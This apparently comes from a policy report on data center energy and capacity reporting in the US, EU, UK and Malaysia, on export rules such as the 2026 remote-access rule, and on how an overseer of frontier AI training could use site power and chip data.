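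Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the reporting section as it stood when senators released the bill in September. The section applied to electricity users, or groups of users at one location, whose main purpose is to house equipment for computing, networking or data storage. AI training and inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency all counted. Computers that support another business, such as those in a factory's control room, did not. This definition would cover the buildings relevant to AI compute governance, but it doesn't separate AI from other computing.

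The confidentiality rules could be less strict here, because the agency publishes most Form EIA-861 data utility by utility. If it did the same for computing sites, the figure for a small utility with a single large data center would in effect reveal that site's consumption, while the figure for a utility that serves fifty sites would show only their total. How much the data reveal about individual sites therefore depends largely on how the agency designs the new questions.

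The September bill also had a 20 MW threshold, but used it to determine which data centers would have to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they make necessary. Sites under common ownership or control could reach the threshold together, and a project built in phases counted if its final size would be at least 20 MW. An AI rule could borrow both ideas to stop a developer from dividing a large cluster into several smaller entries. But a common-ownership test would not catch a developer that rents from several landlords.

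### Other American proposals

Most of the bills that single out large data centers are about electricity costs, and a bill that sets a size threshold does not necessarily require data centers above it to report anything. The clearest example is the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), which would require state regulators to consider making data centers of 100 MW or more pay for grid upgrades. States could decide not to make them pay, as POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* notes, and the bill creates no federal list of these data centers.

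The House passed the data center energy bill on 16 September 2026 by 417 votes to 3, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Financial Express' *Who pays for AI?* reports that an attempt to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent failed the next day, partly because opponents considered it too weak. The House committee had earlier narrowed the bill, whose previous wording could have applied to any project with a peak demand of at least 100 MW, including a factory, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

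Senator Hawley's bill, the *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would produce more information. It sets a threshold of 20 MW of power demand and covers companies that own, operate or maintain a data center, or plan to within five years. According to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to impose certain requirements on data centers*, companies would have to publicly report their power use, forecasts and land purchases. An overseer could use these reports without special access, and could learn of some projects before construction starts.

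Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require operators to report their electricity and water use and would remove a tax advantage for AI data centers. To remove it, tax officials would need a way to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, and an overseer might learn more about a site from their decisions than from its electricity use. But tax records are also confidential, so the overseer would again need legal access.

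An amendment published by U.S. Senator Dick Durbin would have operators report to the states instead. They would report monthly water use, average PUE, the method of any on-site power generation, and projections of energy and water use for at least five years. PUE would make it easier to calculate IT power from facility power, and the information on generation could reveal capacity that a utility doesn't supply. States could also ask for other information, possibly including details about chips.

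A Pennsylvania bill included in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* would require every data center in the state to report its yearly energy and water consumption to the environmental department. New York's governor instead told state agencies in July 2026 to withhold permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until an environmental study was complete, according to POWER. This gives developers a reason to propose sites of 49 MW, so New York's figures could soon show a cluster of projects just below the threshold.

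### Reporting duties in the EU and the UK

The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to send figures to a European database every year, under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation. The first reports were due in September 2024. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

Operators report the site's location, owner and operator, its installed IT power, and its total and IT energy consumption. Officials can use the two energy figures to calculate the site's PUE instead of assuming it. Operators also report water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The EU also asks for server capacity, but its performance measure was designed for ordinary servers and is a poor guide to AI chips. Operators don't have to name the customers who use their hardware or say what those customers train.

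Many operators did not report in the first round, so the published results are not a complete census of European data centers. The European Commission publishes national and EU-wide figures and keeps data on individual sites confidential. But the Commission and the national authorities hold the site data as regulators rather than as statistical agencies, so an AI regulator might get access more easily than in the United States. The energy rules were not written for that purpose, though, and the AI regulator would probably need a clear legal basis.

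The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW for enterprise sites, which serve only their operator's own business. Operators would have to give the regulator their details, manage security risks and report serious incidents. Officials would learn which companies are responsible, but would not get regular reports on energy use or chips.

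The higher enterprise threshold keeps thousands of company server rooms out of the system. It could also exclude an AI developer that trains models in its own building with 8 MW of IT power. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, such a site could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, five times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The next table compares the main reporting duties and proposals:

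| Measure | Threshold and unit | Content | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872, proposed | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Energy use, physical and operational characteristics | US statistical agency | Aggregates only |
| Change to Form EIA-861, passed by Congress | No size limit reported | Computing sites that utilities serve | US statistical agency | Not settled |
| Large-load register, apparently PJM's | 50 MW of load | Large users that utilities report | Grid operator | Not reported |
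| NERC standard, proposed | 50 MW of load and at least 100 kV | Compliance with reliability rules | NERC | Not reported |
| GRID Act, bill | 20 MW of power demand | Power use, forecasts, land purchases | The public | Public |
| EU database, in force | 500 kW of installed IT power | Location, owner, IT power, energy, water, server capacity | National authorities and the Commission | Aggregates only |
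| UK bill as introduced | 1 MW of rated IT load; 10 MW for enterprise sites | Operator's details, security incidents | Regulator | No public site data |

### What an AI overseer would learn

A complete energy form for Lake Mariner would give the site's location and IT capacity, and perhaps its PUE and yearly consumption. Reliable figures would replace Epoch AI's estimates, but the form would not show how Anthropic and G42 divide the site, which jobs they run, or that Google designed the chips. Without knowing the chip type, an overseer might assume H100s and underestimate the site's compute by half.

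The forms would help more with sites that outsiders haven't studied than with the largest campuses, whose addresses and approximate power are already public. A compulsory survey of sites of 1 MW or more would include company-owned sites that don't appear in commercial directories, and officials could learn of a new 60 MW cluster from a grid register.

The benefits an AI overseer could get from these sources depend on which data it can access. The proposed American survey would probably cover the most sites, but anyone who wanted to enforce a rule couldn't see its individual answers. Grid registers cover fewer sites, and their operators may restrict access to protect commercial information or grid security. Unless Congress provides otherwise, an overseer would have to build its list of sites from permits, utility filings and its own requests to companies, and use the national statistics to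 check how many sites the list is missing.

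## Which AI and export rules already depend on the compute at a site?

Energy surveys and grid registers measure electricity, but a few AI and export rules set thresholds in computing speed. These thresholds apply either to all the chips in a cluster or to the share of them that certain customers can use. The United States set one for clusters in 2023 and another for data centers abroad in November 2026. The 2023 threshold was about equal to the capacity of a large data center, and the 2026 threshold is about 67 times lower.

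### The cluster rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The cluster reports had to give each cluster's location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

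At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the order's threshold corresponds to about 50,500 chips, which need 73 MW of IT power, or 88 to 103 MW of facility power. With the chips of the time, the order therefore applied to roughly the same class of site as a 100 MW threshold would have.

But the order didn't specify a number format. The threshold corresponds to 101,000 H100s and 147 MW of IT power in 16-bit operations, but only 25,000 H100s and 37 MW at the higher speed Nvidia gives for sparsity. An owner with 40,000 H100s could have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

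The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, proposed a rule in September 2024. The proposal kept the threshold at 10^20 operations per second but excluded sparsity, raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and called for quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

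Few clusters could have exceeded the threshold when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used a total of 103,000 H100e of compute at the end of 2023, only twice the 8-bit threshold. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 alone had 29 times the threshold. A site with similar chips would reach the threshold at 43 MW of IT power, so the order would cover many mid-sized sites if it were still in force.

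### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated data centers

A week before Trump revoked the order, the outgoing administration's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule sorted countries into tiers and set quotas for individual countries.

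The rule had several exceptions to the ordinary licensing process. One, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies headquartered in close allied countries receive advanced chips without a licence. Another covered small orders, up to a yearly TPP limit per recipient. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts that limit at more than twice the newer rule's 12,000,000 TPP. The limit would therefore be more than 1,500 H100s, or 2.2 MW of IT power. According to JD Supra, the recipient had to sign a certification and tell BIS when it reached the limit. Suppliers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

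For bigger projects, an operator could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to provide detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host country had to give assurances. BIS would have learned far more about an approved site than any energy survey collects, but only about sites whose operators applied.

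The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The association represents companies that would have lost sales, but its point about clusters was fair. The rule had an exception for small orders, but it counted what a recipient bought in a year rather than what it ran at one site.

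BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For the next year and a half, exporters had trouble telling which earlier duties still applied. In mid-2026 BIS confirmed that they still needed a licence for advanced chips destined for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, even if the chips were shipped elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

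The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the country tiers, the control on model weights, the exceptions for allied companies and small orders, and the validated status for data centers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The same document that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a new control on rented compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the practice that led to the control. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips. By one estimate, Chinese companies now use compute abroad equivalent to about a million H100 chips.

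The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency still accepts comments. It restricts shipments to overseas data centers that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies from restricted countries. Its stated aim is to keep those companies from training advanced models on American chips.

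A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a restricted company. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

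An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the rule's threshold equals 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch's count of about 750. The 758 chips need 1.1 MW of IT power, or 1.3 to 1.5 MW of facility power. The newer chips in Colossus 2 reach the threshold with 0.64 MW of IT power. Because TPP adjusts for bit length, the rule avoids the ambiguity about number formats in the 2023 order.

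The hardware threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low for a rule about training advanced models. At 35 percent utilisation, that many H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would need seven months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and six years to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws. WilmerHale calls the hardware threshold notably low and expects more companies to cross it than would have crossed the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders.

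### What counts towards the 12 million

The calculation includes only the access that restricted companies receive, so the size of the site hardly matters. A gigawatt campus without restricted customers would stay under the threshold, but the operator of DayOne Nusajaya, the 473 MW site in Johor, would exceed it by renting a Chinese company H100s that use 0.25 percent of the site's capacity.

Operators must add up the access they provide at linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities with a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the rule by renting 500 H100s at each of ten connected sites. It could perhaps avoid it by using ten unconnected sites, where it would find it very hard to use all the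 chips for one training run but could still use them to serve customers.

It is less clear how to count compute when a site has several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, so that only their combined total is above the threshold. WilmerHale describes the calculation as counting the access that restricted companies receive, which could mean their combined total, while Katten advises operators to track compute per customer group. Morrison Foerster considers how to add up compute one of the main issues for companies to raise before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

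BIS also says that an older control already applies where a restricted company bought the chips or uses more than half of a data center's compute. The more-than-half test and the 12 million TPP threshold cover different cases. A Chinese company that rents all of a site with 600 H100s uses more than half of the site's compute but is below 12 million TPP. One that rents a tenth of a site with 20,000 H100s has access to about 32 million TPP but uses far less than half of the site's compute.

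Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Vanguard USA (2026). The older test may explain this limit, which would no longer be enough at most AI sites. At a site with 10 MW of IT power full of H100s, 49 percent of the capacity is more than four times the new threshold.

### Duties for suppliers and operators

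The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, so BIS expects suppliers to make inquiries. They must obtain records of how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

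According to Katten, the rule also applies if a customer elsewhere trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one, so checking the customer's identity is not enough. A Singaporean start-up that rents 2,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese client could bring the data center under the rule, even if the client never logs in to a machine there.

The duties continue after delivery. If an operator starts to provide restricted companies with access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, which needs authorisation. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and the rule has no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad. Before the new rule, a legal advisory on Mondaq (2026) warned that operators could be liable under export law even if they only host their tenants' servers, and advised them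 to find out which chips they host, who owns them and who uses them.

Data centers that already provided this much compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. BIS decides these applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to China.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos a social media user sees. The exemption applies only if the customer uses the compute for nothing else, and the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much TPP it receives. A cluster that recommends videos during the day and trains a language model at night would not qualify, but nobody could detect the training from the site's address, power or chips. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by saying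 that operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days.

### Monthly reports from five countries

A separate requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips there, whatever the size of the order and whoever uses the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, probably because the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries.

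No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction to BIS. Katten's list of main points assigns the reporting duty to the American recipient, but its detailed explanation and Morrison Foerster assign it to the exporter. The monthly reports list the parties and their parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

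Over time, BIS could use these reports to build a fairly good record of new American-owned AI compute in the five countries. The record would leave out chips that arrived earlier. It would also miss some customers, because a cloud company may rent the same chips to someone else after the report.

Oracle's business in Johor shows how the two requirements combine. As an American company, Oracle could receive more chips in Malaysia without a licence if its suppliers filed the reports. But ChinaTalk believes that ByteDance uses a large Oracle cluster there, and the remote-access control would apply to Oracle too for chips that serve a Chinese company above the threshold.

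### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. It now maintains that a rule from October 2023 already covered some of these rentals, and it encourages companies that may have broken the rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as a retroactive ban.

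WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The control on shipping chips has the firmest legal basis. The requirement that existing data centers get a licence to continue a service is more open to challenge, and according to WilmerHale the rule doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

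### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors (GPUs) they import. The government also wants to know where each data center is and which operators and hyperscalers are involved. It has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 have started operating.

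Johari said he was concerned about re-export because some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later sent them to other countries. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post.

The plan soon narrowed. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. He also said his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable, since operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had promised them confidentiality. Colocation operators may not know the final users themselves.

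GPU imports and electricity use would be more informative together than separately. A company that declares 30,000 H100s needs about 44 MW of IT power to run them all. If its site draws only 5 MW month after month, most of the chips are switched off or somewhere else, and an inspector has good reason to visit. Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, also says such comparisons can be useful, but that it is "virtually impossible" to determine the number of chips from power consumption alone.

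The narrower duty makes it less informative to compare a site's power draw with its declared chips. A site that draws 50 MW and declares 30,000 H100s may have all of them. But it could draw the same power if the operator had re-exported half of them and replaced them with Chinese chips, which it doesn't have to declare.

Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. The digital ministry expects to put a data center bill before parliament in 2027. The American transition period will have ended by about then.

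### Units, parties and data compared

| Rule | Unit and line | IT power with H100s | Who has to act | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked 2025 | 10^20 operations per second in one cluster | 73 MW at 8-bit, 147 MW at 16-bit | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Location and total computing power |
| AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, never enforced | More than 24 million TPP per recipient a year | More than 2.2 MW | Supplier and recipient | Chips received, recipient's certification |
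| Remote-access rule, in force | 12 million TPP for restricted companies, across linked sites | 1.1 MW | Supplier and data center operator | Customers, their owners and clients, compute they can use |
| Licence for five countries, in force | Any covered chip | No lower limit | Supplier | Recipient's headquarters; chips and TPP for US companies |
| Malaysia's plan | Number of US-controlled GPUs, electricity use | No threshold announced | Data center operator | GPU imports, electricity use, customers |

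None of these rules has a threshold in megawatts. The drafters of the 2023 order probably didn't use one because they wanted to find sites where someone could train a very large model, and power is a poor guide to that. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100e. A similar American site would fall below the order's 8-bit threshold, while one with the chips of Colossus 2 would cross it at 43 MW. A 100 MW threshold would wrongly include the first site and miss the second at that size.

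BIS also has a legal reason to count chips. American export rules still apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the country, but BIS has no authority over the electricity supply of a building in Johor. A supplier can also calculate the TPP of a shipment from the data sheet and the invoice, but may not know how much power the building has.

Under the remote-access rule, using the same chips in the same building can be lawful for one customer and prohibited for another. That makes the rule much harder to check than the 2023 order would have been. Officials could have checked a report on a cluster against satellite images, permits and chip sales. BIS needs contracts, ownership records and usage logs to check a claim that a data center has no restricted customers, and most of these are privately held and outside the United States.

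### What site data could add to enforcement

Capacity data can rule out few data centers under the remote-access rule. With chips as efficient as Google's at Lake Mariner, the threshold corresponds to only 0.54 MW of IT power, so almost any site with a substantial amount of AI hardware could exceed it. A register of sites above 50 or 100 MW would leave out most of these sites. The EU's energy database starts at 0.5 MW, so it should include nearly every European site that could exceed the threshold, provided its operator has reported.

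Site data are more useful for checking where chips went. Suppose suppliers have shipped 100,000 H100s to a cloud company in Southeast Asia whose known data centers have 40 MW of IT power. That is enough power for about 28,000 of the chips. The other 72,000 may be in storage, in a data center that BIS doesn't know about, or in China. Even if the true capacity were 1.4 times higher, at 56 MW, more than 60,000 chips would still be unaccounted for.

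The check works only for large discrepancies. If a company diverts 2,000 chips out of 30,000, the missing 3 MW is well within the error of an outside estimate, even though those chips provide more than twice the compute that triggers the remote-access rule. To catch smaller diversions, officials would need to count or track the chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would have BIS require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support, according to Mondaq.

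BIS could also use site data to decide whom to question first. It can't examine every customer list in the five countries by February 2027, but a few campuses probably hold much of the AI compute there. Records of fibre connections between campuses would help it decide which sites count as linked. Without those records, operators might interpret "linked" in their own favour.

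## What could an overseer of frontier training do with capacity data?

Export officials could use site data to decide which data centers to ask about first. An overseer responsible for frontier training as a whole could also use the data to plan its staffing, set a registration threshold, check what companies declare, and watch for new sites. Rough totals are enough for some of these tasks, but others need facts about chips and customers that no public source has.

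### Sizing an inspectorate

An overseer planning its staff needs to know how many sites there are, roughly how large they are and where, and how long each visit takes. The public figures are good enough for this when the sites are large. Suppose teams of four inspectors visit each site twice a year for five days, and spend the same amount of time on preparation and reports. Each site then takes 80 inspector-days a year. If there are 200 large sites worldwide and each inspector works 220 days a year, the overseer needs about 73 inspectors. It needs about 62 for 170 sites and 109 for 300.

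The number of inspectors needed depends more on the type of inspection than on the exact number of data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. The same arrangement at 200 data centers would require 400 inspectors.

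Inspections of mid-sized sites are harder to plan because the number of sites is uncertain. The 2023 estimate is 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW, which would need 120 to 480 inspectors at two visits a year. That range is too wide for a treasury to approve a budget. The number of sites is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The overseer could start with large sites and use registration forms to count the others.

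### Choosing which sites to question

Public estimates of compute exist for many of the largest AI sites, often with the names of the chips' owner and user. An overseer could start by sending letters about the five largest sites, which account for 28 percent of the IT power in Epoch AI's directory.

Size alone is a poor basis for ranking the rest of the list. An overseer may not need to write to a gigawatt campus whose user has already reported its training runs. It might write first to a site with 60 MW of IT power and no known user. With chips like those in Colossus 2, and under the assumptions of the earlier examples, that site could perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, almost four times the threshold in the California and New York laws.

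Outside the United States, missing operator names are a smaller problem than the number of affected projects suggests. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects in their dataset, but those projects accounted for only 36 percent of the investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, those without an identified operator accounted for 25 percent of the value. American companies operated 56 percent of the AI projects by value, so the US government could send many of its questions to them. These shares come from public announcements up to late 2024, and Chinese projects are under-represented.

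Existing public data are accurate enough for this task, because an operator that receives an unnecessary letter can reply with its chip count.

### Setting a registration threshold

A registration threshold determines which sites an overseer learns about without searching. The next table compares four thresholds, all in facility power. The site counts come directly from 2023 figures or are derived from them, so today's numbers are higher. Pilz and Heim gave no counts for 50 MW or 1 MW, so those counts are interpolated, assuming that the number of sites changes smoothly between the sizes they did estimate.

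The burden is based on 8.7 hours per site per year, the time the US Energy Information Administration expects operators to spend on its proposed survey. The last two columns give the largest 90-day training run possible at a site just below the threshold, assuming a PUE of 1.2, 8-bit precision and 35 percent utilisation.

| Threshold | Sites worldwide, 2023 | Hours of paperwork a year | Unregistered run with H100s | Unregistered run with Colossus 2's chips |
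|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | About 140 (110 to 225) | 1,200 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50 MW | About 210, interpolated | 1,800 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 MW | About 540 (335 to 1,325) | 4,700 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 MW | About 3,000, interpolated | 26,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The figure for 1 MW is the least certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, uses the same 2023 estimates and gives only a range of 1,325 to 30,000. As a rough check, the American survey is expected to get 1,400 responses, so if the United States has a third of the world's data centers, as Pilz and Heim thought, the world total would be about 4,200.

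With a registration threshold of 100 or 50 MW, a developer could do training runs covered by the California and New York laws at an unregistered site. With a 10 MW threshold, a developer using the newest chips would need about 170 days at such a site to reach those laws' 10^26 FLOP. With a 1 MW threshold, it would need more than four and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 170 days to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

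Lowering the capacity cutoff from 100 to 10 MW adds about 400 sites. Lowering it from 10 to 1 MW adds about 2,500 more, but probably few of those have a large AI cluster. The 10 MW cutoff is therefore the best of the four for an overseer concerned with the American thresholds.

Another reason to stop at 10 MW is that an overseer could check a 10 MW register from outside much more easily than a 1 MW register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test in which an image classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. They attribute this to cooling equipment. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, while a 1 MW site can use the same equipment as a hospital or hotel. They warn that their limit depends on this one analysis. Recognising a data center in an image is also easier than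 finding one somewhere in a large country.

A two-step form would reduce the burden. Every site above 10 MW could report its operator, its IT power and whether it holds more than 5,000 H100e. Only sites above that second threshold would have to list their chips, the owners and the largest customers. If a quarter of the 540 sites spent 8.7 hours each on the long form and the rest spent an hour each on the short one, the total would be about 1,600 hours instead of 4,700.

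A site just below 10 MW could hold almost 10,000 H100e of new chips, so the rule should also cover any site with more than 5,000 H100e, whatever its power. An unregistered site would then need at least 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilisation. The rule would also need to count linked sites together, because otherwise a developer could combine several small ones.

### Checking declared chips against power and chip sales

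A site can't run more chips at full load than its power supply allows. If an overseer can measure a site's peak power, it can calculate a limit:

Maximum number of chips at full load = measured facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per chip

Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s, which need 29 MW of IT power, and the site's meter shows a peak of 48 MW. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the site has 34 to 40 MW for its hardware, enough for 23,600 to 27,600 H100s. The declared chips don't account for 5 to 11 MW of that. Ordinary servers could be using it, but so could 3,600 to 7,600 undeclared H100s. In 90 days, those H100s could perform 1.9 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

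If the peak were well below 29 MW, some of the declared chips might be missing, as in the Malaysian example, or the operator might be running all 20,000 at reduced power.

The meter also doesn't show which chips are drawing the power. At the densities given earlier, 40 MW of IT power could supply about 19,000 H100e of Huawei's chips at Horinger, 27,600 H100s, 47,000 H100e of the chips in Colossus 2, or 56,000 H100e of Google's chips at Lake Mariner. The compute behind the same reading can therefore vary threefold.

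*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this comparison "power accounting" and describes it as difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI hardware with other hardware. The measurement must also include any electricity generated on site.

A monthly electricity bill doesn't show what the chips compute, but a meter that takes readings more often might give some indication. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a site meter taking at least two readings a second could usually distinguish training from inference, but the study had no measurements from a real data center.

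An overseer could also check capacity data against chip sales. Epoch AI has already attributed most of the world's AI compute to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million H100 equivalents unaccounted for.

A million H100e in one place would need about 850 MW of IT power if the chips were like those in Colossus 2, and outsiders would almost certainly notice such a site. The same chips spread over 100 sites would need only 8.5 MW at each. An overseer can use sales records to find that chips are missing and capacity data to rule out some places they might be, but may still be unable to locate them.

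Most of the data for these checks exist, but different parties hold them. Utilities have meter readings, manufacturers and distributors have sales records, and operators know which chips they have. An overseer would need legal access to all three kinds of data.

### Early warning from construction

An overseer has time to prepare while a large new site is being built. At Huawei's Horinger campus, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the opening of the first AI building. In that time, an overseer could have asked who would own the chips, arranged access for inspectors and required a separate meter for the hardware. The images and permits needed to track construction exist for many of the largest projects, and they are much more reliable than announcements.

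Chip upgrades and rentals of existing clusters involve little or no visible construction. To notice them in time, an overseer would have to follow chip deliveries and large rental contracts.

The same limits apply to proposals to stop construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centers, and that legislators in at least 12 states have introduced similar bills. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. The article opposes such pauses, arguing that they would worsen the concentration of wealth, and favors democratic oversight of how AI develops. Officials could check a construction ban partly with satellite images, but they would need a way to tell AI data centers from others. A ban on new buildings alone would also not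 stop owners from upgrading the chips in existing ones.

### What states would declare under an international agreement

Researchers have also proposed agreements under which states would limit AI training and check each other's compliance. Most are about chips rather than megawatts. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, six satellite surveillance and five monitoring of power consumption.

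Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into a declared facility and submit a register of these clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

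The register does not record a site's power capacity, and at this scale the figure would hardly help. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kW of IT power, less than a twentieth of the threshold for the EU's energy database. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s because that many would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even at 50 percent utilisation. They think that clusters of 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000. They are uncertain about clusters of 1,000 and acknowledge that those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

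Their appendix therefore proposes registration in stages. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would follow within two years. Capacity data would be most useful on the first day, when officials need a list of large sites to secure. Electricity records could add undeclared sites to that list. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters to make sure that none has become a secret data center.

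They expect this order to bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because a few large sites hold most of them. Their calculation uses the size distribution in the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, which probably over-represents large, publicised systems, so small clusters may hold more chips than the calculation implies.

Facility data matter more in the confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues describe as one possible path to the full agreement. The United States and China would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of the data centers used for their most consequential AI systems. Other countries could voluntarily report how many of their data centers exceed agreed thresholds. Each side could compare the other's list with public estimates and ask about any missing site. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist,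 but this exchange would require much less.

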